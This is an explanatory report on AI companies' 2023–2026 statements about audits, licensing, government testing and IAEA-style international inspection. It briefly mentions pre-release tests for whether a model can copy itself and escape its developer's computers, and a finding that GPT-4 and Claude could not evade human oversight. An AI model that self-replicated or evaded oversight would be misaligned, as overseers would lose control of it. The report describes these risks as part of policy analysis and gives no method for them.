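# What frontier AI companies have said about international oversight and inspection, 2023 to 2026

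## What oversight of an AI company can consist of

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, and training one at this level takes so much computing power that only a few firms attempt it. Since 2023 these firms have made many public statements about who else should be able to check what they build. Some have called for an international agency with inspectors, others for government testers or private auditors, and several have changed their position. Most of the statements use the same few words ("audit", "testing", "independent") for arrangements that differ greatly in what outsiders can see and whether they can stop anything.

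*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need to look inside AI companies because publication alone cannot earn well-founded trust. Many of the details that bear on safety, it argues, are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It adds that firms in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading confidential accounts and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Some of the paper's authors have an interest in the growth of auditing because they work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, but the problem they describe would exist regardless.

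### The companies and the public testers

Six companies matter most to this history. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains Gemini. Microsoft trains its own models, rents computing power to other developers and is a major investor in OpenAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of its models, so anyone could download and run them. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok.

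Two public bodies test these companies' models. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organization inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It lists testing leading systems before their public release among its tasks. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on February 14, 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

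Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Its page on NIST's website now has the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name probably changed again because of an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms still in use on government websites in December, and the center's page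 still uses "CAISI" in its list of news.

### From self-reporting to inspection

Self-reporting is the weakest form of oversight. The company's own staff test a model and decide which results to publish, usually in a document that accompanies the release. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to show and have no power to stop the company. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave as one reason for founding a public institute that, although developers might do their own safety research, no common standard governed its quality or consistency. Careful reading cannot make up for this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

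A company can also invite an outsider to run an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The evaluator gets access to the model, sometimes before the public does, and to any background information the company provides. But the company picks the evaluator and agrees the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, with terms that the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The evaluator can warn the company, and everyone else if the contract allows it, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

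With government testing access, a state body evaluates the company's models and can draw on knowledge that private testers lack. According to the UK government, only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require access to very sensitive information. A state body also need not depend on the company for its budget. CAISI concentrates on what its page calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and works through voluntary agreements with developers. It signed new agreements with three companies in May 2026. These provide for evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

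Voluntary access does not give CAISI or UK AISI the power to block a model's release. If either finds something alarming, only the company, or another arm of the state using its own legal powers, can hold the model back. NIST also gives CAISI the task of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a role that fits poorly with any international scheme.

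A third-party audit covers more than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor might examine the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of the company's decisions, and might interview staff. This broader access matters because a test of the released product would miss harm from a model that the company never releases, which can occur if somebody steals the model or if it misbehaves while employees use it internally.

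The same paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, based on how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper places the best practice of early 2026 at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet technically or organizationally feasible. A company that promised a "full independent audit" at that date was therefore promising, at most, an audit that could not rule out such deception.

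An auditor can refuse to give a company a clean report, but its power to stop anything depends on whether others, such as an insurer, a government buyer or a regulator, act on the refusal. An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits also has a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to lose the ability to shop around for a lenient firm, and people who move between auditing and industry to observe a cooling-off period. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies.

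Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access close to an employee's. An audit finding can become outdated within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it, but embedded evaluators can watch those changes on the internal systems and ask about them. They may also see models that the public does not know exist. They cannot give orders, so their influence comes mainly from what they may say publicly, which the agreement granting them access also governs. They do not necessarily work to a fixed standard, so they can know far more than an auditor without certifying anything.

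Licensing is the first form of oversight in which the checker holds a veto. A public authority must approve an activity before it may begin, much as a drug regulator must approve a new medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. For AI, the activity might be training a model above some size, releasing it, or running a large data center. The applicant must give the authority whatever information the law requires and show that it meets the conditions. The company has to wait for approval, even if the authority is slow. This is the main reason licensing appeals to people who worry about catastrophe, and it is also the main complaint of people who worry about delay or about shutting out small competitors.

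International inspection comes last because it has the widest reach. The inspectors answer to a body that many states have set up together, so no government has to take a rival's word for what happens in the rival's laboratories. They could in principle see as much as an auditor does. But the ranking does not hold for the power to stop a company, since a national licensing authority can forbid a company to proceed, while the best-known international inspectorate can forbid very little.

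### How nuclear safeguards work

That inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which OpenAI held up as a model in 2023. Its inspections require the consent of states, which they give by concluding a safeguards agreement with the agency. Most states must do so under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, according to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2022), prohibits states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those states to accept safeguards. The state then declares its nuclear material and activities, and the agency checks that everything declared is there and that nothing has been left out, which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), calls correctness and completeness. The IAEA says its inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, verify the inventory, take environmental samples, and install seals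 and cameras that keep working after they leave. Routine inspections can be unannounced, but under the basic agreement they cover only "strategic points" through which material should flow. States that also accept a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, must give access to all buildings on a nuclear site, in most cases at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two. In 2024 the IAEA covered 190 states and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals.

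Article XII of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens after a breach. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can curtail assistance to it and call for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend its privileges of membership. The article does not provide for the agency to close a plant, so the agency depends on the state to do that, or on pressure from other states. VCDNP counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022, and a recent case shows how the process can stall. In September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security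 Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reported that Russia and China can veto any sanctions there. By the time of the vote, inspectors had had no access to key Iranian sites since June 2025.

Private firms are also subject to international inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from an agency in The Hague routinely visit commercial chemical plants to check that none is producing warfare agents under cover of peaceful manufacturing, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

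### Seven questions to put to a promise

The IAEA's rules run to many pages because they specify who can go where, when, and what happens next. Company statements about AI oversight are often a sentence or two long. Seven questions help establish how much such a statement commits the company to, and whether it is more than what economists call cheap talk.

1. Who inspects? Company staff, a hired firm, a government institute and an international agency have different loyalties and different legal powers.
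2. What do they inspect? It may be only the finished product, or also unreleased models, the security of the weights and the way managers take decisions.
3. What triggers the inspection? Possible triggers include a release, the start of training, a serious accident, a date in the calendar, or the company's own wish.
4. Who chooses the inspector, and who pays?
5. Who may publish the findings, and can the company cut or delay them?
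6. What follows a failure? The answer can range from a private conversation to a legal ban.
7. Can the company withdraw, and what would withdrawal cost it?

Suppose an AI company makes this promise: "Before we release our most powerful models, we will invite independent experts to test them, and we will act on what they find." The company hasn't named the experts or specified their qualifications. They would test its models, but not examine its security or internal decisions. Because the promise only requires testing before release, staff could use a dangerous model inside the company for a year before anyone had to look at it. The company would choose the experts itself, despite calling them independent, and it has said nothing about payment or publication. Acting on their findings could mean anything from canceling the release to adding a line to the user manual. Nothing prevents the company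 from later withdrawing the promise.

Now suppose the company adds that it will release no such model until a named government institute has tested it and published the results. The company can then no longer pick a friendlier tester for each model, and the public will learn what the tester found. But the model does not have to pass, so the company could release one with terrible results as soon as they were published and still keep its word.

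## The 2023 call for an international agency like the IAEA

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Six days later, the company wrote that the world would probably need an international authority like the IAEA. That summer, Anthropic instead asked for compulsory tests under an American agency, and Google preferred existing regulators to a new one. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped write a study of what international bodies could do about AI and why each might fail.

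### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry. His most precise answer in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing came when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted an agency that licenses any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

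Such an agency could have vetoed his own company's products. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman was vaguer about which models would need a license. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power ("compute") that goes into a model, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs. The second might already have covered the chatbots of 2023, since Marcus had just told the senators about research in which language models changed their users' views. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence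 (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, and not for what models could do at the time. He said AGI might take a long time.

The IAEA came up when Durbin asked how any authority could regulate AI from outside the United States. Marcus had already proposed an international agency in *The Economist*, and Altman supported the idea. Altman said the United States should act first, but "to be effective we do need something global", and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He conceded that this sounded naive but thought it could work because few advanced chips existed, their supply chain offered a point of control, and the US government had power over the companies involved. When Senator Lindsey Graham later objected that no scheme would work without dealing with China, Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of standards or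 controls had global effect. This is a much weaker demand, because American export rules on chips could meet it without international inspectors.

### "Something like an IAEA"

Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post signed by Altman, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

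One paragraph of the post covers the agency. It opens by predicting that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The sentence contains three hedges ("likely", "eventually" and "something like") and no date.

The authority would cover any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. OpenAI gave no figure for either. The choice between them matters because an inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and the electricity they use, even before training has finished, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy would make the scheme workable.

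Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers comply with safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a system and how they secure it. It should focus on existential risk to humanity and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

OpenAI expected the agency to be established in stages. Companies could first agree voluntarily to begin doing some of what it might one day require. Individual countries could then put those requirements into effect, and the agency would follow. Only the first stage was within OpenAI's control, and the post does not name any requirement the company would adopt or a date for adopting it.

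OpenAI said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other Internet technologies, so the exemption covered everything it was selling in 2023.

OpenAI's post answers some of the seven questions from the previous section. The inspector would be an international authority, though OpenAI did not say which states would run it. It would inspect systems, their security and their deployment, but the post does not mention inspecting how managers make decisions. Its powers would apply to developers that crossed the threshold, and those that failed inspection could face limits on deployment. OpenAI did not say who would choose and pay the auditors, or who could publish their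 findings. The post calls for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, but OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. As for withdrawal, the company had made a forecast and a recommendation rather than a promise, so Altman broke no formal commitment when he argued before the Senate in 2025 against requiring government approval for new models.

### How far the nuclear model fits

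Inspection is the only power on OpenAI's list that the IAEA clearly has, and it depends on the state's consent. OpenAI did not mention consent when it wrote that "any effort" above the threshold would be subject to the authority. IAEA inspectors themselves audit a state's nuclear accounts, but they do not test whether a reactor is safe to run. The agency publishes safety standards, but these are advisory for states except in projects it assists, and its safety review teams come only by invitation. The state is also responsible for guarding plants against theft.

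OpenAI's proposal was closer to an international licensing authority than to the IAEA. The biggest difference is that OpenAI wanted an authority that could tell a developer how widely to release a system, while the IAEA cannot order a plant to close. The same post also suggests an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI capability may grow each year, backed by the new organization's power. Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent, since they do not limit how many reactors a country builds.

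The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognizes from its duty to accept safeguards, though they open some civil sites voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their main Chinese competitors operate in the United States, Britain and China, which are three of those five. An AI agency would therefore need these governments to grant a kind of access that the treaty never required of them.

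The comparison with the IAEA works better for deciding what to monitor. Nuclear inspection is possible because a bomb needs material that is scarce, hard to make and countable. Advanced chips had some of these properties in 2023. But a trained model is a file that can be copied, and counting chips will not show where the copies went.

### Amodei's tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee on July 25. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) focuses on the misuse of biology, a nearer danger than superintelligence. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people do this. Some steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the models of the time could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that, without safeguards,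 models might supply all of it within two or three years.

Amodei asked for a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models would have to pass a battery of safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. The companies had just made voluntary commitments to the White House to do some testing of this type. Amodei wanted legislation to make the tests mandatory for all models and forbid the deployment of any that failed. He acknowledged that this could lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said a slowdown might be necessary. Altman's proposal also included tests that a model must pass, but Amodei was more definite about when they should take place and how they might affect the industry.

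Amodei suggested NIST as the overseer because measurement is its specialty. He also wanted funding for research on testing itself, which he described as a science in its infancy. He warned at the hearing that without good measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency took on the task, provided that it happened fast, with 2025 or 2026 as the target. He also agreed that regulators should be able to recall a model if the tests had missed something.

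Amodei did not propose an international agency. His first written recommendation was to secure the supply chain for chips and models so that the United States kept its lead, and he argued that giving up the technology would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values". Of the two academics beside him, Stuart Russell of Berkeley supported an international coordinating body, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal said that safety rules should apply in every country and that the United States needed to agree on them with China. Because Amodei's plan depended on one government, Congress could have enacted it without negotiating abroad, but the plan could not have bound a developer in another country except by keeping chips from it.

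### Google's filing and the DeepMind paper

In April the Commerce Department had asked for views on how to hold AI developers accountable, and its telecommunications agency counted roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). Google's comment opposed what Altman had asked the Senate for. As quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), the company wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach", with a central agency like NIST informing the regulators of each sector, "rather than a 'Department of AI'". Financial and health regulators, for example, would still oversee how banks and hospitals used AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, explained in OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* that AI would affect so many sectors that it needed regulators who understood the nuances of each. At the May hearing, IBM's Montgomery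 had similarly argued for rules on particular uses of AI and no new agency.

This approach puts expertise where people use AI, but it lacks a check at the point where Altman and Amodei wanted one. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous before any bank or hospital has adopted it, and no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for it at that stage. NIST could not provide that check by itself. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* cited NIST's lack of authority as the problem with letting it set the rules.

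A month later, three Google DeepMind researchers published a paper with eight co-authors, including Bengio and Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI and later led the 2026 study of auditing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes four bodies that states might set up or assemble from existing ones.

| Body | Precedents | Task | Weaknesses the authors state |
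|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Little existing research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The IAEA and the civil aviation agency, ICAO | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting; states may not join; unclear which systems to cover |
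| Frontier AI Collaborative | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Obtain advanced AI and give underserved countries access | Could spread dangerous technology; access alone may not help |
| AI Safety Project | The physics laboratory CERN | Conduct safety research on a large scale | Companies may refuse access to models; takes safety researchers away from them |

Only the second resembles the agency OpenAI proposed, though its monitoring role is optional. Ho and colleagues rank the possible kinds of monitoring by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organization could instead check whether each state had adopted and enforced good rules, which is roughly how ICAO works. The most intrusive is detecting and inspecting large data centers, "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards", an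 idea they attribute to "some observers". They warn that agreement becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

OpenAI's post does not explain why a state would accept inspectors, but Ho and colleagues describe some possible incentives. States could make access to advanced AI or computing power conditional on joining the organization. They could also refuse imports of AI from countries it had not certified, much as they keep out flights from countries without ICAO certification. A government might still fear that others would cheat in secret, or that inspectors would pass its secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection of large training runs without exposing secrets. They also note that verification was hard to negotiate for the Chemical Weapons Convention and that the attempt to negotiate it for the Biological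 Weapons Convention failed.

The paper reads as a study of options and does not claim that its grouping is the best one. It calls the Governance Organization valuable only if AI poses global risks that technical defenses in single countries cannot handle. The paper did not commit Google to anything. Together with the June filing, it suggests that Google's researchers were willing to consider international inspection while its policy staff argued against a new domestic regulator.

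### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union was the one place where legislators were already far along with a general AI law, the AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper on the draft law. According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (2023), the paper argued against classing general-purpose systems as high-risk, a label that would bring legal requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

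The public learned of this on June 20, 2023, when *TIME* published *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), based on documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Altman was touring world capitals at the time and speaking of the need for global regulation. The text that the European Parliament approved that month included some of OpenAI's proposed amendments. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* explained that the text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It placed a smaller set of requirements on "foundation models", a category that OpenAI had encouraged. Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

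OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its input, and that it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft based on that experience. According to the International Business Times, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticized the white paper, saying that OpenAI was telling officials to "trust us to self-regulate".

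On May 24, two days after the post about an IAEA for superintelligence, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. By the end of the week, he had written on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

The lobbying is consistent with the post, since in both OpenAI wanted to keep heavy regulation away from its existing products. The white paper also predates the call for an agency by eight months. But the lobbying is better evidence of which rules OpenAI was then prepared to accept, because the law it worked to lighten would soon apply to it. The strict authority it supported would apply only at some unknown future date, so supporting it required nothing of the company in 2023.

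### Objections and answers

Durbin did not think the nuclear precedent applied to AI. He said that government had been involved in nuclear technology from the first day, whereas AI was private innovation that did not stop at borders. Altman replied that the United States had leverage over the companies and their chips. Private ownership does not rule out inspection, since commercial chemical plants are inspected. Borders are a harder problem, and Altman's answer to Graham about China shows that he had no firm view of how an agency would get China to take part.

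Other doubts concerned the threshold. Ho and colleagues note that billions of people already use AI, and that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next. They also cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027, and inspectors would have many more developers to watch. A regulator can move the threshold, as Altman told Ossoff. But lowering the compute limit to keep up with better algorithms brings in more and more small developers, while leaving it unchanged lets dangerous models fall below it. OpenAI cited the falling cost of building superintelligence and the rising number of builders to argue that nobody could reliably stop the technology, but the same trend would also make inspection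 harder.

An international agency could also take too long to set up. The IAEA was founded in 1957 (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*), twelve years after the first atomic bombs. OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within ten years, so it proposed starting with voluntary steps and national laws, which would be quicker than a treaty. That works only if companies and governments take these steps, and if the steps are strict enough to make a difference before the agency exists.

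The more suspicious critics thought licensing would favor established companies, which can more easily spare the money and staff time a license requires. The R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* makes a free-market version of the complaint, arguing that regulators who dwell on worst cases treat AI products as "guilty until proven innocent" and put them through costly certification. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI and others of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added to the suspicion by publishing its own licensing plan in the same week of May.

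Altman's defense was that the burden would fall on his own company. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported his view that oversight should focus on the few firms able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. He repeatedly told the senators that he did not want to hold back startups, researchers or open-source developers. This is a good answer for startups that intend to stay small, but one that hoped to overtake OpenAI would eventually have to cross the threshold and get a license from an agency that had dealt with OpenAI from the start.

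Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired both hearings and wanted a new agency, also warned in July that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate. He said AI was too important to let that happen, and proposed letting people sue the companies directly so that enforcement would not depend on the agency alone. He asked the three witnesses, including Amodei, to support the idea, and noted for the record that he saw heads nodding.

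## Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license models and data centers

On May 25, 2023, three days after OpenAI called for an international authority, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a plan for domestic AI regulation. He endorsed Altman's request for an agency to license powerful models. He also proposed licensing the data centers that train and run those models, so that a developer could not avoid the agency by not applying for a license.

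The plan has five points. It calls on governments to build on the risk-management framework that NIST published in January 2023 and to require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It also calls on them to write laws that match the way companies build AI products, to make AI more transparent and more accessible to academics and nonprofits, and to work with companies on the social problems AI brings. The points on safety brakes and new laws both include licensing.

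### Two licenses

Smith described AI as a stack of technologies and proposed different rules for three of its layers. Applications such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot are at the top, models such as GPT-4 are beneath them, and infrastructure, meaning data centers full of specialized chips, is at the bottom.

He thought existing laws would mostly be enough for AI applications. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not use AI to do so either. Regulators would need more AI experts to enforce such laws, but in many areas they wouldn't need new laws.

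Developers of "highly capable" models would need a license from a new agency. They would have to notify the agency before large training runs, assess whether the model had dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have internal and external experts test it extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way. The agency would then license the model for permitted uses, and only in a licensed data center. Monitoring would continue after release.

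To get its own license, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. It would then have to protect the models it hosted and share information about threats with the developer and the agency. It would also have to be able to intervene if a customer's own controls on an AI system failed, for example at a utility that let AI run its grid.

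Smith anticipated the objection that an AI more capable than people might get around such brakes. He replied that outside testers at the Alignment Research Center had found that GPT-4 and Claude were not capable enough to evade human oversight. This finding was reassuring about the models of 2023, but it did not show that the brakes would work on stronger ones. Smith called for continued testing.

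Requiring a licensed data center would also have greatly affected open models. Read literally, the plan would have stopped Meta from publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, because people could then run it outside a licensed data center. Smith did not discuss this effect when he set out the licenses.

### What a cloud provider would have to do

Smith modeled his method of enforcement on rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are, and monitor transactions for anything suspicious. Microsoft called its version "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. A developer would have to know that its cloud provider (the company renting it computing power) had a license. The company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was, at least for sensitive uses. Knowing the content meant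 labeling AI-generated content so that the public could recognize it.

Suppose a startup wants to rent 10,000 advanced chips for 90 days to train a model above the threshold. It would need a license for the model, and it would have to notify the agency of the run and use a licensed data center. The provider would have to check the startup's identity and license. Smith also suggested that providers report any use of computing power on the scale of a large training run, which would include this rental. The agency could compare that report with the startup's notice and investigate the startup if it had not sent one.

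Smith did not say when the provider must refuse a customer. But a license to train would have little effect if providers could serve unlicensed customers, so the startup would presumably have to show its license before the provider served it.

A dishonest customer could try to stay below the reporting threshold by splitting a rental among providers. This rental comes to 900,000 chip-days. If providers had to report only rentals above 500,000 chip-days, the startup could train for 30 days with one provider, save the partly trained model, and continue with a second provider and then a third. Each provider would supply 300,000 chip-days and report nothing. To detect this, the agency would need a much lower threshold and would have to match reports from competing providers.

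Even with this gap, Microsoft's proposal was the most specific from any company in 2023, because it explained how a government might find a developer that ignored the rules, which Altman had not explained to the Senate. Amodei was stricter about the tests and wanted to forbid the release of any model that failed them.

### What Smith left open

Smith gave no figure for the threshold. He suggested basing it first on the computing power used in training, which he called an imperfect measure, and moving "in short order" to a measure based on capabilities. Microsoft offered to help governments define the threshold, so it would have helped decide which of OpenAI's models needed a license.

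He also did not say whether a foreign data center could obtain a license, or what would happen if a developer trained a model in an unlicensed foreign one. GPT-4 already ran in data centers in several other countries, and he acknowledged that moving a model's weights across a border was trivial. He hoped national licensing would give countries with similar goals a basis for cooperation.

He also did not say who would carry out the inspections. The plan mentions external experts but does not explain who would choose or pay them, or whether the agency would send its own staff into data centers.

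On licensing, Microsoft promised to share its expertise, help governments set the requirements, and support enforcement, all of which depended on a government acting first. It also promised, whether or not governments acted, to adopt NIST's framework over the summer, publish a yearly transparency report, and have experts from outside the product team (who could still be Microsoft employees) try to break high-risk systems before release.

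### What Microsoft stood to gain and lose

Microsoft itself would have needed licenses. It had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips near Des Moines, Iowa, exclusively for OpenAI, which had used it to develop GPT-4. A slow agency could have delayed OpenAI's next model and the Microsoft products that depended on it. Strict customer checks might also have driven some business to foreign cloud providers.

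The complaint that licensing favors established companies also applies to cloud providers, and the plan would probably have steered developers toward the largest ones. Smith answered that license holders did not have to be large companies and that developers could qualify with their own data centers. Microsoft would also have learned about the training plans of any rival that rented its chips, and the lightest rules would have applied to applications, where Microsoft does much of its business. But Microsoft would have had little reason to propose a license for its own data centers if it only wanted to burden its competitors.

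In Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023) said that a legislative framework by Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley contained many of Microsoft's principles. He again asked for safety brakes and the three "know your" duties.

### The customer-identification rule of 2024

The idea of requiring cloud providers to check their customers predates Microsoft's plan. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules making American providers verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before anyone could trace them. When the department asked for comments that year, Microsoft and Google Cloud warned that regulation could damage providers operating in the United States (Friedman, 2021, *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse*). In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department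 to also require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

The department combined the two in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have treated the startup in the example very differently depending on its nationality. If the startup were American, the provider would have had to record its name, address, contact and payment details, and IP addresses, but not verify its identity or report the training run.

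If the startup were French, the provider would have had to verify its identity and that of any foreign individual who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. The provider would then have had 15 days to report the deal. The report would have covered the estimated number of computations, the planned dates of the run, the chips, and how the startup protected its weights. It would also have listed any incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to the weights.

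The provider could have started the run without waiting for a reply. It would have had to cut off foreign resellers that ignored the rule after a warning. The Commerce Secretary could have barred particular customers or countries over malicious hacking. The bureau proposed civil fines of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations.

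The rule was much narrower than Microsoft's plan. OpenAI is American, so the rule would not have covered its training runs in Iowa. It also did not treat the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers, which might have let the French startup avoid it. Like Smith's plan, it left the threshold to be set later, in this case by the Commerce Secretary.

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the bureau received nearly 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order, and called know-your-customer rules costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The Chamber's argument is plausible for hackers, who need only a few cheap servers and can use a false name. It is less convincing for large training runs, because few customers rent thousands of chips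 for months, and providers have strong commercial reasons to know who those customers are.

The software industry association SIIA (2024) objected that privacy statutes let the government obtain subscriber information only through legal process, and that logging foreign customers' internet addresses without a court order would be illegal. An executive order cannot override a statute, so if SIIA was right, Congress would have had to change the law. Hosting companies wanted to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models, as i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposed. That would spare providers from examining their customers' work, but a customer with something to hide could sign a false certification.

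When the government proposed a know-your-customer rule, Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", as Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. The request does not contradict the 2023 plan outright, because Smith had suggested customer checks for sensitive uses and reports on large training runs, whereas the proposed rule would have made providers collect data on every customer.

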